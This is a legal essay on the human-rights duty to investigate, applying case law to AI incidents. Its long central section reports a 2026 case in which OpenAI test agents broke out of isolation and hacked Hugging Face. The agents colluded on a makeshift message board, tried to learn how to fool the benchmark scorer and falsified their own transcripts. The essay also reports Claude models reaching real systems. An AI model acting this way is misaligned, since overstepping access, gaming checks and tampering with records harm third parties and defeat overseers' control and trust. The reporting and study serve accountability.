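# What an Adequate Investigation of a Serious AI Incident Would Legally Require

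## What human rights law means by an effective investigation

In human rights law, the duty to investigate is a state's obligation to find out how a death or grave harm happened. Lawyers also call it the procedural obligation, because it concerns what a state does after the harm. The substantive obligations concern the killing itself and the protection of life beforehand. Courts derived the duty to investigate from treaties on the right to life, which do not state it explicitly. They first did so in cases about soldiers, police and secret detention, and later extended the duty to deaths in prisons, in hospitals and on the roads. They call an investigation effective when it is independent, adequate, prompt, open to sufficient public scrutiny and accessible to the victim's family.

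The same duty can arise when an AI system plays a part in the harm. A chatbot might encourage a user to kill himself, or a hospital's triage software might send a dying patient home. An agent (an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps with little human direction) might shut down equipment that people's lives depend on. Each would be a serious AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use contributes to death, grave injury, major damage or loss of control. The treaties date from 1950, 1966 and 1969 and contain nothing about AI. Some of their requirements still apply directly, because the duty depends on the death and its circumstances rather than the instrument. Others extend to AI only by analogy with older cases, and some of what people now ask of AI investigations is merely a proposal.

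### How courts derived the duty

On 12 September 1981 several heavily armed men in civilian clothes seized Manfredo Velásquez, a student, in a car park in central Tegucigalpa, Honduras. He never reappeared. Between 100 and 150 people disappeared in Honduras from 1981 to 1984, many of them in the same way. In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988) the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies the American Convention on Human Rights, held unanimously that Honduras had violated Velásquez's rights to liberty, humane treatment and life.

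The judges found the duty to investigate in Article 1(1) of the Convention, under which states undertake to "ensure" the rights it contains. To ensure a right, they reasoned, a government has to organise its whole apparatus so that people can enjoy that right. It must therefore prevent, investigate and punish violations, and compensate the victims. Honduras had done none of this. Its courts had not processed a single petition to have Velásquez brought before a judge. The armed forces, which were themselves accused, had run the only investigation the government offered, and officials had asked relatives of the disappeared to bring conclusive proof themselves. The judges added that this inaction would have breached the Convention even if nobody had proved that Honduran agents took Velásquez.

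The part of the judgment that matters most for AI incidents concerns private wrongdoers, because the developer (the company that builds a model) and often the deployer (the company or public body that uses it) will be private. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state is responsible for its own lack of due diligence in preventing a private act or responding to it, not for the act itself. It said that private parties whom a government fails to investigate seriously are "aided in a sense by the government".

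Seven years later the European Court of Human Rights reached the duty through a shorter argument, in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988 soldiers of the SAS, a British special forces unit, shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar, believing that they were about to detonate a car bomb. The three were unarmed and carried no detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. Their families complained about the killings and about the inquest, the public hearing before a coroner and jury into how the three had died. They argued that there had been no independent police investigation, that the jury came from a garrison town, and that the soldiers' lawyers had received witness statements in advance while the families' lawyers had not.

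Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights begins: "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that a ban on arbitrary killing by state agents would be ineffective in practice if no procedure existed for reviewing what those agents did. It concluded that Article 2, read with the general duty in Article 1 to "secure" Convention rights, requires by implication "some form of effective official investigation" when state agents or others kill people by force.

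The judges found no violation in the investigation. The inquest had lasted nineteen days and heard seventy-nine witnesses, and the families' lawyers had cross-examined soldiers and police. The judges held that its alleged shortcomings had not substantially hampered a thorough examination, and they declined to specify what form an investigation should take. They ruled against the United Kingdom, by ten votes to nine, over the planning of the operation. The soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them. But one soldier's report, which amounted to saying that he could not rule out a car bomb, had reached them as a definite identification, and the authorities had made too little allowance for the chance that their intelligence was wrong.

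That second holding is a useful analogy, though it does not apply directly to a company's software because it concerns the substantive right and the conduct of state agents. An inquiry that examined only the four men who fired would have missed the failures for which the United Kingdom was responsible. An inquiry into a death involving an AI model could make a similar mistake if it examined only the model's final output or the employee who acted on it, and left out the people who chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided what it could do unsupervised.

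Later judgments supplied the conditions that *McCann* had left open. The registry of the European Court of Human Rights summarises them in its *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). The duty to investigate now arises when someone dies, disappears or suffers life-threatening injuries in violent or suspicious circumstances, whether the suspect is an official, a private person, someone unknown or the victim himself. It also covers deaths from alleged negligence, but the Court has applied the standards to these cases piecemeal and with adaptations, so what a state must do depends on the kind of harm.

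The registry illustrates the scope of the duty with examples that include violence between prisoners, domestic violence, suicide, medical care and road accidents. None of these examples involves an AI system, so applying the case law in the *Guide* to AI requires reasoning from other kinds of death. The *Guide* is a selection of leading and recent cases up to 28 February 2025, and a court or treaty body may have ruled on an AI incident that it does not include.

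### Which texts bind and which guide

Treaties bind the states that have joined them. Treaties protecting the right to life include the European and American conventions and the United Nations' International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 6 prohibits the arbitrary deprivation of life. The United States, where several leading AI developers are headquartered, has ratified the Covenant but not the American Convention. A judgment of the European Court binds the state in the case and shows the other states in the European Convention how the Court will read the same words. The registry's *Guide* is only a summary and does not bind the Court.

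The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, gave its fullest reading of Article 6 in *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018. The Committee wrote that states must investigate where they "know or should have known of potentially unlawful deprivations of life". The purposes are to bring those responsible to justice, promote accountability, avoid a denial of justice and draw lessons so that the violation does not recur. The Committee also considered that a criminal investigation is normally necessary, and that states must generally not deal with violations of Article 6 by administrative or disciplinary measures alone. The Covenant is binding, whereas lawyers generally treat the comment as a weighty interpretation of it but not as a source of obligations in its own right. The Committee also worded some requirements more strongly than others, writing that investigations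 "must always" be independent and prompt but that states "should" disclose relevant details to the next of kin.

The practical detail is in *The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death (2016)*, which the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights published in 2017. Lawyers and forensic scientists in Minnesota led the drafting of the original in the 1980s because investigators of suspicious deaths had no international reference, and an international team revised it between 2014 and 2016. It covers the legal duty to investigate and forensic practice, including details such as how to label bones. The Protocol is an expert document, not a treaty, and the people who revised it are responsible for its contents. It has gained authority through use. The European and Inter-American human rights courts have drawn on it, and the UN Human Rights Committee wrote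 that investigations should follow it.

The Protocol therefore mixes statements of existing law with advice, so readers have to judge its force passage by passage. According to OHCHR, an investigating body must at least have the legal power to compel witnesses and require the production of evidence, and the Protocol cites a judgment of the European Court for this. Its recommendation that a trained liaison officer keep the family informed is good practice, but a state could meet its obligations to the family in some other way.

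### The standards

The European Court of Human Rights lists independence first among its requirements for an effective investigation. The people who direct the investigation and those who carry it out must be sufficiently independent, both formally and in practice, of anyone who may be held responsible. The Court does not require absolute independence.

To be adequate, an investigation must be capable of establishing what happened and identifying those responsible. The authorities must take whatever reasonable steps they can to secure the evidence, and base their conclusions on a thorough, objective and impartial analysis of all the relevant elements. Under OHCHR's version of this standard, investigators should also look for policies and systemic failures that may have contributed to the death.

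An investigation must start promptly and proceed with reasonable expedition. Delay can damage the inquiry beyond repair and give the impression that the authorities tolerate what happened or had a part in it.

Enough of the investigation, or of its results, must be open to public scrutiny to secure accountability in practice as well as in theory, but the authorities do not have to publish every police report. The next of kin must in all cases be able to take part as far as their legitimate interests require, though investigators need not carry out every step that a relative requests. OHCHR would also have the authorities pay for a lawyer where the family could not otherwise participate effectively.

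Other bodies list mostly the same requirements but group them differently. The UN Human Rights Committee used seven adjectives (independent, impartial, prompt, thorough, effective, credible and transparent), and the Protocol has four headings. None of these lists can be applied mechanically. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the variety of situations cannot be reduced to a bare checklist of investigative acts, and it judges each investigation on its facts and with regard to the practical realities of the work. Where a state agent has caused a suspicious death, the Court requires the national authorities to scrutinise the investigation particularly strictly.

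Lawyers describe adequacy as an obligation of means, not of result. Nobody has a right to a prosecution or a conviction, and a lack of findings alone does not make an investigation defective. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights made the same point in 1988, but added that a state must not treat the investigation as "a mere formality preordained to be ineffective".

This distinction matters for AI because experts often cannot say why a model produced a particular output. If investigators obtained the records of a fatal exchange, reran the model under the same conditions, consulted qualified specialists and still could not explain what it did, the state would probably have met its duty, by analogy with the existing cases. The state would be in a much weaker position if its investigators had simply adopted the developer's account, even if that account later proved correct. The European Court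 of Human Rights has found investigations inadequate where the authorities accepted accused officials' account without hearing any other witnesses, and it regards a failure to follow an obvious line of inquiry as decisive.

The authorities must also act on their own initiative once they learn of a matter. They cannot wait for relatives to lodge a formal complaint or leave them to conduct the inquiry. For killings in which state agents may have been involved, the European Court of Human Rights has held that a civil lawsuit by the family does not count towards the state's duty, and that paying damages does not discharge it. One reason is that the true circumstances may be known largely to officials alone, and the family can make little use of its other remedies until an official investigation reveals them.

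A bereaved family faces a similar imbalance with an AI developer, which may hold nearly all the records that could explain the model's behaviour. One can therefore reasonably argue that a state should not leave fact-finding in such a case to private litigation. But this is an argument by analogy, since the Court was dealing with facts that the state itself might be hiding. A judge could answer that a civil court can remove much of the difficulty by ordering the company to disclose its records.

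The authorities have to learn of an event before they can act on their own initiative. Incident reporting, which means notifying an authority or a database of an event, can give a state the knowledge that triggers its duty to investigate. The state does not satisfy that duty if an official files the report and nobody follows it up.

### States, companies and remedy

The duty to investigate falls on states, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights described it as the state's "own legal duty". A company that investigates its own model's part in a death may produce valuable evidence, but this does not fulfil the state's duty. That duty extends to investigating companies. The UN Human Rights Committee wrote that states must take steps to stop private entities from arbitrarily depriving people of life and, where this happens, to investigate it, punish those responsible and provide a remedy.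 The Committee mentioned hospitals, transport companies and security firms. These are only examples, and an AI developer is also a private entity, so the Committee's statement applies to it directly. Whether a given death was an arbitrary deprivation of life is a separate question.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, address the responsibilities of companies themselves. They build on a UN framework with three pillars: the duty of states to protect people against abuse by third parties, the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, and better access to remedy for victims. Under the second pillar, companies should act with due diligence to avoid infringing people's rights and should address harm in which they are involved. This is an expectation, not a treaty obligation, and the *Guiding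 Principles* expressly state that they create no new obligations in international law.

The principles' most useful guidance for investigations concerns remedy. Under Principle 25, a state must take appropriate steps to ensure that people affected by business-related abuse in its territory or jurisdiction have access to an effective remedy. According to the commentary, which the non-profit organisation Shift reproduces with the principle in *Pillar 3*, states' duty to protect can become weak or even meaningless unless they investigate, punish and redress such abuse. Investigation helps make a remedy possible because a family that cannot find out what a system did will struggle to show that anyone owes it a remedy.

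Many deployers will be public bodies, such as a police force that buys a system for assessing threats or a hospital that uses one for triage. According to the United Nations, states keep their human rights obligations when they privatise services that affect people's rights, and they should maintain adequate oversight when they contract such services out. If the state controls a company, or the company's acts are otherwise attributable to the state, abuse by the company may be a violation by the state.

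The sources agree less about harm that crosses a border, which is common with AI because a model built in one country may have users in most others. In 2011 the United Nations took the position that human rights law did not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, and did not generally forbid it either. The UN Human Rights Committee went further in 2018, saying that states must take appropriate measures to ensure that corporate activities taking place at least partly on their territory are consistent with the right to life where they have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people elsewhere. On that reading, a developer's home state would have obligations towards a victim in another country. It is less clear whether those obligations include a full investigation of a foreign death, because the Committee refers to legislative and other measures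 and to the victim's right to an effective remedy.

### The evidence an AI system leaves

The AI models behind today's chatbots and agents consist largely of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the models give useful outputs. Because no programmer writes a model's behaviour line by line, investigators usually cannot find the cause of a harmful output by reading code, as they might with an ordinary software fault. They have to piece it together from several kinds of record.

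The transcript, the record of one run of the model, is the nearest thing to an eyewitness account. It contains the instructions the model received, its outputs and its use of tools. The deployer may have written instructions that the user never saw, so a copy of the conversation from the victim's phone can be incomplete. Some transcripts also include the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. This can suggest why the model did what it did, but it is also an output and may not match the computation that led to the answer.

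Logs are time-stamped entries that the software around the model records automatically. They can show which version of the model was running, which account called it, what other systems it reached and whether a person approved a step. If an agent has acted on other organisations' computers, those organisations will hold part of this record.

With the weights, an investigator can run the same version of the model again and vary the conditions. Specialists with the right access can also study its activations, the values it computes internally as it runs. Weights and activations together make up the model internals. Training records cover the data the model learned from, the behaviour that training rewarded, the tests the developer ran and the decisions it made on the results. They are relevant to why the model behaved as it did and what the developer knew before the incident. A deployer may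 hold the transcripts and some of the logs but have no access to the weights or training records, so investigators will often need to request evidence from more than one company.

The Minnesota Protocol says investigators should recover and preserve all material that helps to prove the cause of a death, the identity of those responsible and the surrounding circumstances. This rule is broad enough to cover model weights and transcripts, although the Protocol does not list them among its kinds of evidence. OHCHR specifies that the material includes telephone logs and digital evidence from phones, computers and other electronic devices. It also asks investigators to check sources against one another where they can, and to document everyone who has held an item of evidence from its collection to its appearance in court. For a transcript that a developer has exported from its own servers, that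 record would have to begin inside the company.

*Benzer and Others v. Turkey* (2013) concerned the bombing of civilian villages by military aircraft. The European Court of Human Rights found the investigation inadequate because the authorities had never examined the flight log, which was key to identifying those responsible. In an AI case, a log showing which model ran, and on whose instructions, could be just as important.

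## The 2026 outside inquiry into OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then allowed three outside researchers to study the agents' records on its premises. The published accounts mention no injuries, but the intrusion exposed private data and credentials. It was a serious AI incident because OpenAI lost control of agents it had meant to confine. The researchers described in detail what they could and could not examine, so later sections can compare their inquiry with the legal standards point by point.

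### The incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to its public products. It intended the agents to work separately, in isolated environments without access to the public internet.

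Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of these agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched came to use this improvised message board. By the end of 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it.

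On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face left exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private information. Hundreds of agents left their tasks to join the attack, and about 700 took part in total. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

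When Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in the company's own research systems, and the files they recovered included Hugging Face credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them.

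OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Executives at other AI companies demanded more details, and OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after finishing a review "along with external advisors", as Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. Hugging Face published its own technical account within days. One of the employees who worked on the account told Fortune (2026) that the agent had behaved somewhat cautiously and "wasn't trying to break things".

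### What the researchers agreed to

Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. He worked on the inquiry under a contract with METR. The researchers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening.

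OpenAI set the period the outside researchers could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. It told them it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the software package service that day, and 13 July because it was the date of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The researchers had no mandate to check whether the start date was right. Nearly all the records they read came from 7 July or later.

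The agreement listed seven questions. The researchers were to establish which models took part, what instructions they had received and what they did, in order. They were also to examine the agents' reasoning, any steps to conceal their actions and any collaboration between them. The seventh question, which OpenAI asked them to add, was whether the design of the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

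The other six closely resembled questions that METR had published shortly before as a model for such inquiries, but the model went further. The Decoder reported that METR wanted independent investigations of root causes, and the agreement with OpenAI left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

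The inquiry also did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how good OpenAI's own investigation was, or whether its planned remedies would be effective. The agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems fell outside the period it covered. The inquiry therefore examined the agents' conduct but hardly examined that of the people who trained, tested and supervised them.

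METR took no fee from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. The researchers valued this use at roughly $400,000.

OpenAI had agreed from the start that the researchers could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. The researchers kept the right to state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them describe the gap, and they stated that it had not. Most of the removals they described were on intellectual property grounds. For example, their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' chain of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty verbatim quotes, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and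 used the main model.

OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the researchers made edits in response. They exchanged drafts from 1 August until 24 August. Both organisations' reports came out on 26 August.

### Six days on the premises

The original plan was for two days. On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. The researchers asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board, whose 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had selected the records.

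On 3 August the researchers sent OpenAI an optional proposal for a broader set of records, adding that they were willing to go ahead with what they had if the report stated its limits. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that assembling everything would take substantial extra time. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to question its staff and continue the analysis. In the draft that followed, they warned that the transcripts probably contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the calculation, reached a similar result and invited them back on 15 and 16 August, when it gave them 1,196 transcripts it had found with a simple search. Some of these duplicated the earlier ones. The researchers ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which by their own sampling check captured a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

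The researchers learned only on their third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records. A report written after the planned two days would have omitted this.

Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine researchers at OpenAI and described them as forthcoming. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They relied on OpenAI's word for several facts, including that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical to the incident had happened between 26 June and 6 July.

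They also had no way to question or rerun the model that had done most of the attacking. OpenAI had trained this internal research model to be highly persistent and never intended to release it. OpenAI told them that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and that its own researchers could not use it either. The inquiry therefore relied on what the agents had written and done during the incident, without experiments on how that model would behave under different conditions.

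### An OpenAI model as the analyst

Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, and many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The researchers used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading and checked selected passages by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol is a publicly available OpenAI model and was one of the two models involved in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged the difficulties this caused. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

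A subtler problem was that the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with an innocuous description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

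The researchers also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have. They judged that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that they could not have completed a comparable investigation in the time they had without AI help. Their numerical findings, such as how many agents used the board, are easier to rely on than their account of the agents' motives and deceptions, because they could check many of the counts against the records by more than one method.

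### What they found

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. All or nearly all of them had started with an ordinary ExploitGym task. Under the instructions, an agent was to use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used another method. No one at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

Hundreds of agents worked together on shared projects. One agent with a large budget took over the research of the agent that had founded the board. When active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Other agents adopted rules for claiming tasks, vetoing plans or telling one another to wait. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs but might help the rest.

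According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

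Many agents recognised in their chain of thought that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers found an agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. They also found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

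The findings on concealment were mixed. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but seldom about hiding from people. They also worked together on ways to falsify the record of their actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones, because successful tampering would be hard to detect in the same records.

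The researchers answered yes to OpenAI's added question. Impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating, and large budgets had given them days to organise it.

### OpenAI's own report

Fortune (2026) put the outside report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37. OpenAI's report covers much of what the outside researchers had to leave out, including the weeks before the attack. OpenAI traced the first message between agents to 12 May, during training. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders connected it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run.

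On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the package service offline. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and let the cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at that time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these episodes as warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on. OpenAI said more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

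The company also examined the main model's training and found that cheating had increased over the training runs. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they had no legitimate reason to access. In rare cases, agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training had reinforced this too. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

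The report also describes the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, in which agents gained administrator control of part of the company's research systems on 19 July. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and used material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI found that the attack had not affected customer data.

In its plan of action, OpenAI promises tighter network isolation, wider monitoring of chains of thought, changes to training and a central process for responding to incidents. OpenAI said its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The outside researchers could not test that claim because safeguards and remedies were outside the scope of their inquiry. OpenAI also engaged other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but they were working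 for OpenAI's lawyers.

The two reports differ on at least two points. OpenAI described the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues thought that learning about the scorer mattered more to the agents. OpenAI also wrote that no tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but the researchers found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

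### A precedent, and objections to it

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was under way and gave them more than a thousand transcripts with the chains of thought intact. Its staff also made time for questions during a busy period.

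In a footnote, they added that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stood by their substantive conclusions.

Some critics praised the researchers but objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. Some of them wanted a neutral body with the same access as federal transport accident investigators. Others complained that OpenAI's report revealed almost nothing about how the company's models or employees had reasoned. This complaint is partly justified. For example, the report records the advice not to stop the June run but doesn't give the reasons for it.

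The history of the three visits partly answers the first complaint. After drafts exposed gaps in its evidence, OpenAI supplied more, and the report then cast greater doubt on the reliability of OpenAI's records. But each extension was OpenAI's choice, and the researchers could not compel one.

### What officials did next

Before either report appeared, fifteen US state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection and other laws, told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 4 August 2026). The request covered notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls.

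Alabama went further on 24 August, when its Attorney General announced a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or answers, and accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) covers OpenAI's affiliated companies, employees and board members. It defines the intrusion to include all events described in OpenAI's public account and any related events, so the subpoena is not limited to the agents' behaviour.

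Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena around the start of October. By then OpenAI had disclosed further incidents involving its agents. Duball also noted press reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

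Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on 2 November that Delaware's Department of Justice had then served an investigative subpoena, a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. These steps are demands for information, not findings about what OpenAI did or whether it broke the law.

### The inquiry at Anthropic

In late July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said that it had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet.

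The company signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. Its published terms are broader in some respects than those at OpenAI. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, compared with the two days OpenAI originally planned, and the parties can agree to extend it.

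Anthropic found new evidence while preparing for the inquiry. Its scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found the first three cases but missed a separate batch. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company came across that batch in August while compiling material for METR. The batch contained a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system.

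METR published two other assessments of Anthropic in the autumn, both separate from the incident inquiry, and their terms varied widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

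## Which AI incidents the legal duty covers

The duty to investigate that courts derive from the right to life does not strictly apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which reportedly hurt nobody. If the same agents had shut down a hospital's network and a patient had died, the duty would have applied, at least in a country that is party to the European Convention on Human Rights. A state's obligations after a death depend on who caused it and how. The European Court of Human Rights requires an official investigation under strict scrutiny when state agents may be responsible. When a private person or company was negligent, the court usually accepts a civil remedy but requires a criminal investigation in exceptional cases.

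These categories come from European case law. The UN Human Rights Committee has set out nothing as detailed.

### State agents, negligence and the exceptions

When state agents have used lethal force, the investigation must be capable of determining who used it and whether it was justified. The European Court of Human Rights applies several criteria, including the function the person performed, to decide who counts as a state agent. A contractor who operates an AI system for a police force might therefore qualify.

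When a private person's negligence kills someone, the state owes the family a judicial system that can establish the facts, hold those at fault accountable and provide redress. The Court has applied this rule to the death of a man hit by a falling tree at a health resort and to a grenade explosion in a pizza parlour. Civil courts can satisfy the rule without criminal proceedings. After a death from medical negligence, the authorities may wait for the relatives to bring proceedings, though not after other accidents. If triage software wrongly sent a patient home and the patient died, the family might have to start the proceedings.

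The remedy must also work in practice. The Court has found violations where medical negligence proceedings took too long, where compensation was too low, and where relatives had no legal way to claim for non-financial harm. By the same reasoning, a right to sue an AI developer could be challenged if the family could not obtain the records needed to prove its case.

The leading case on the exceptions is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). On 28 April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul, killing nine close relatives of a man who lived in the slum beside it. Two years earlier, experts had warned in a report that the tip had no means of preventing such an explosion. The city council took no urgent measures and opposed a court application to close the site temporarily.

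Police arrived on the day of the accident, and within three months two mayors had been sent for trial. The European Court of Human Rights called this promptness exemplary but still found a violation. The trial concerned only "negligence in the performance of their duties", did not decide whether the mayors were responsible for the deaths, and ended in suspended fines worth about €9.70. The European Court disregarded the compensation that a Turkish court had awarded the applicant, because in such a case no payment could replace a criminal-law response.

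They gave two main reasons for treating the accident more like a killing by force than like ordinary negligence. First, public authorities are often the only bodies that know enough to work out how such a complex accident happened. Second, the officials had gone beyond carelessness. When officials fully realise the likely consequences of a dangerous activity and fail to use their powers to avert them, a failure to prosecute may itself violate the right to life. The investigation must therefore identify both the officials involved and the shortcomings in the regulatory system.

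*Case of Durdaj and Others v. Albania* (European Court of Human Rights, 2023) concerned an explosion on 15 March 2008 at Gërdec, where workers were dismantling old munitions. The explosion killed 26 people and injured about 300. Albania's Ministry of Defence had set up the site, and the American company that won the contract had passed the work to an Albanian company. The workers had no safety training, and some were children aged 10 to 16. Although nobody had intended to kill, the Court required a criminal-law response because of the scale of the disaster and because state officials were involved. By analogy, a government that hired a company to run a dangerous AI system could not use the contract to avoid this duty.

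The investigators at Gërdec concluded that the fire had probably begun when propellant on a pushcart ignited, though they never established exactly why. They also documented the failures that had made the site unsafe. The Court found this adequate. It also accepted that none of the main defendants was convicted of homicide, because their convictions for offences such as breaching safety rules referred specifically to the deaths and injuries. It still found a violation, because the victims had no effective part in the criminal trial and the case against the former defence minister was still pending more than fourteen years later. By the same reasoning, investigators who cannot explain a model's behaviour should still establish how people came to rely on it and which precautions those people omitted.

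### When nobody knows the cause at first

A state cannot choose the civil route merely because a death looks like an accident. Under the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Mustafa Tunç and Fecire Tunç v. Turkey* (2015), which concerned a death during military service, the state must conduct an effective investigation if it is initially unclear whether a death was accidental and unlawful killing is at least arguable on the facts. The investigation's purpose is to confirm or refute each hypothesis, so a later finding that the death was an accident does not make it unnecessary.

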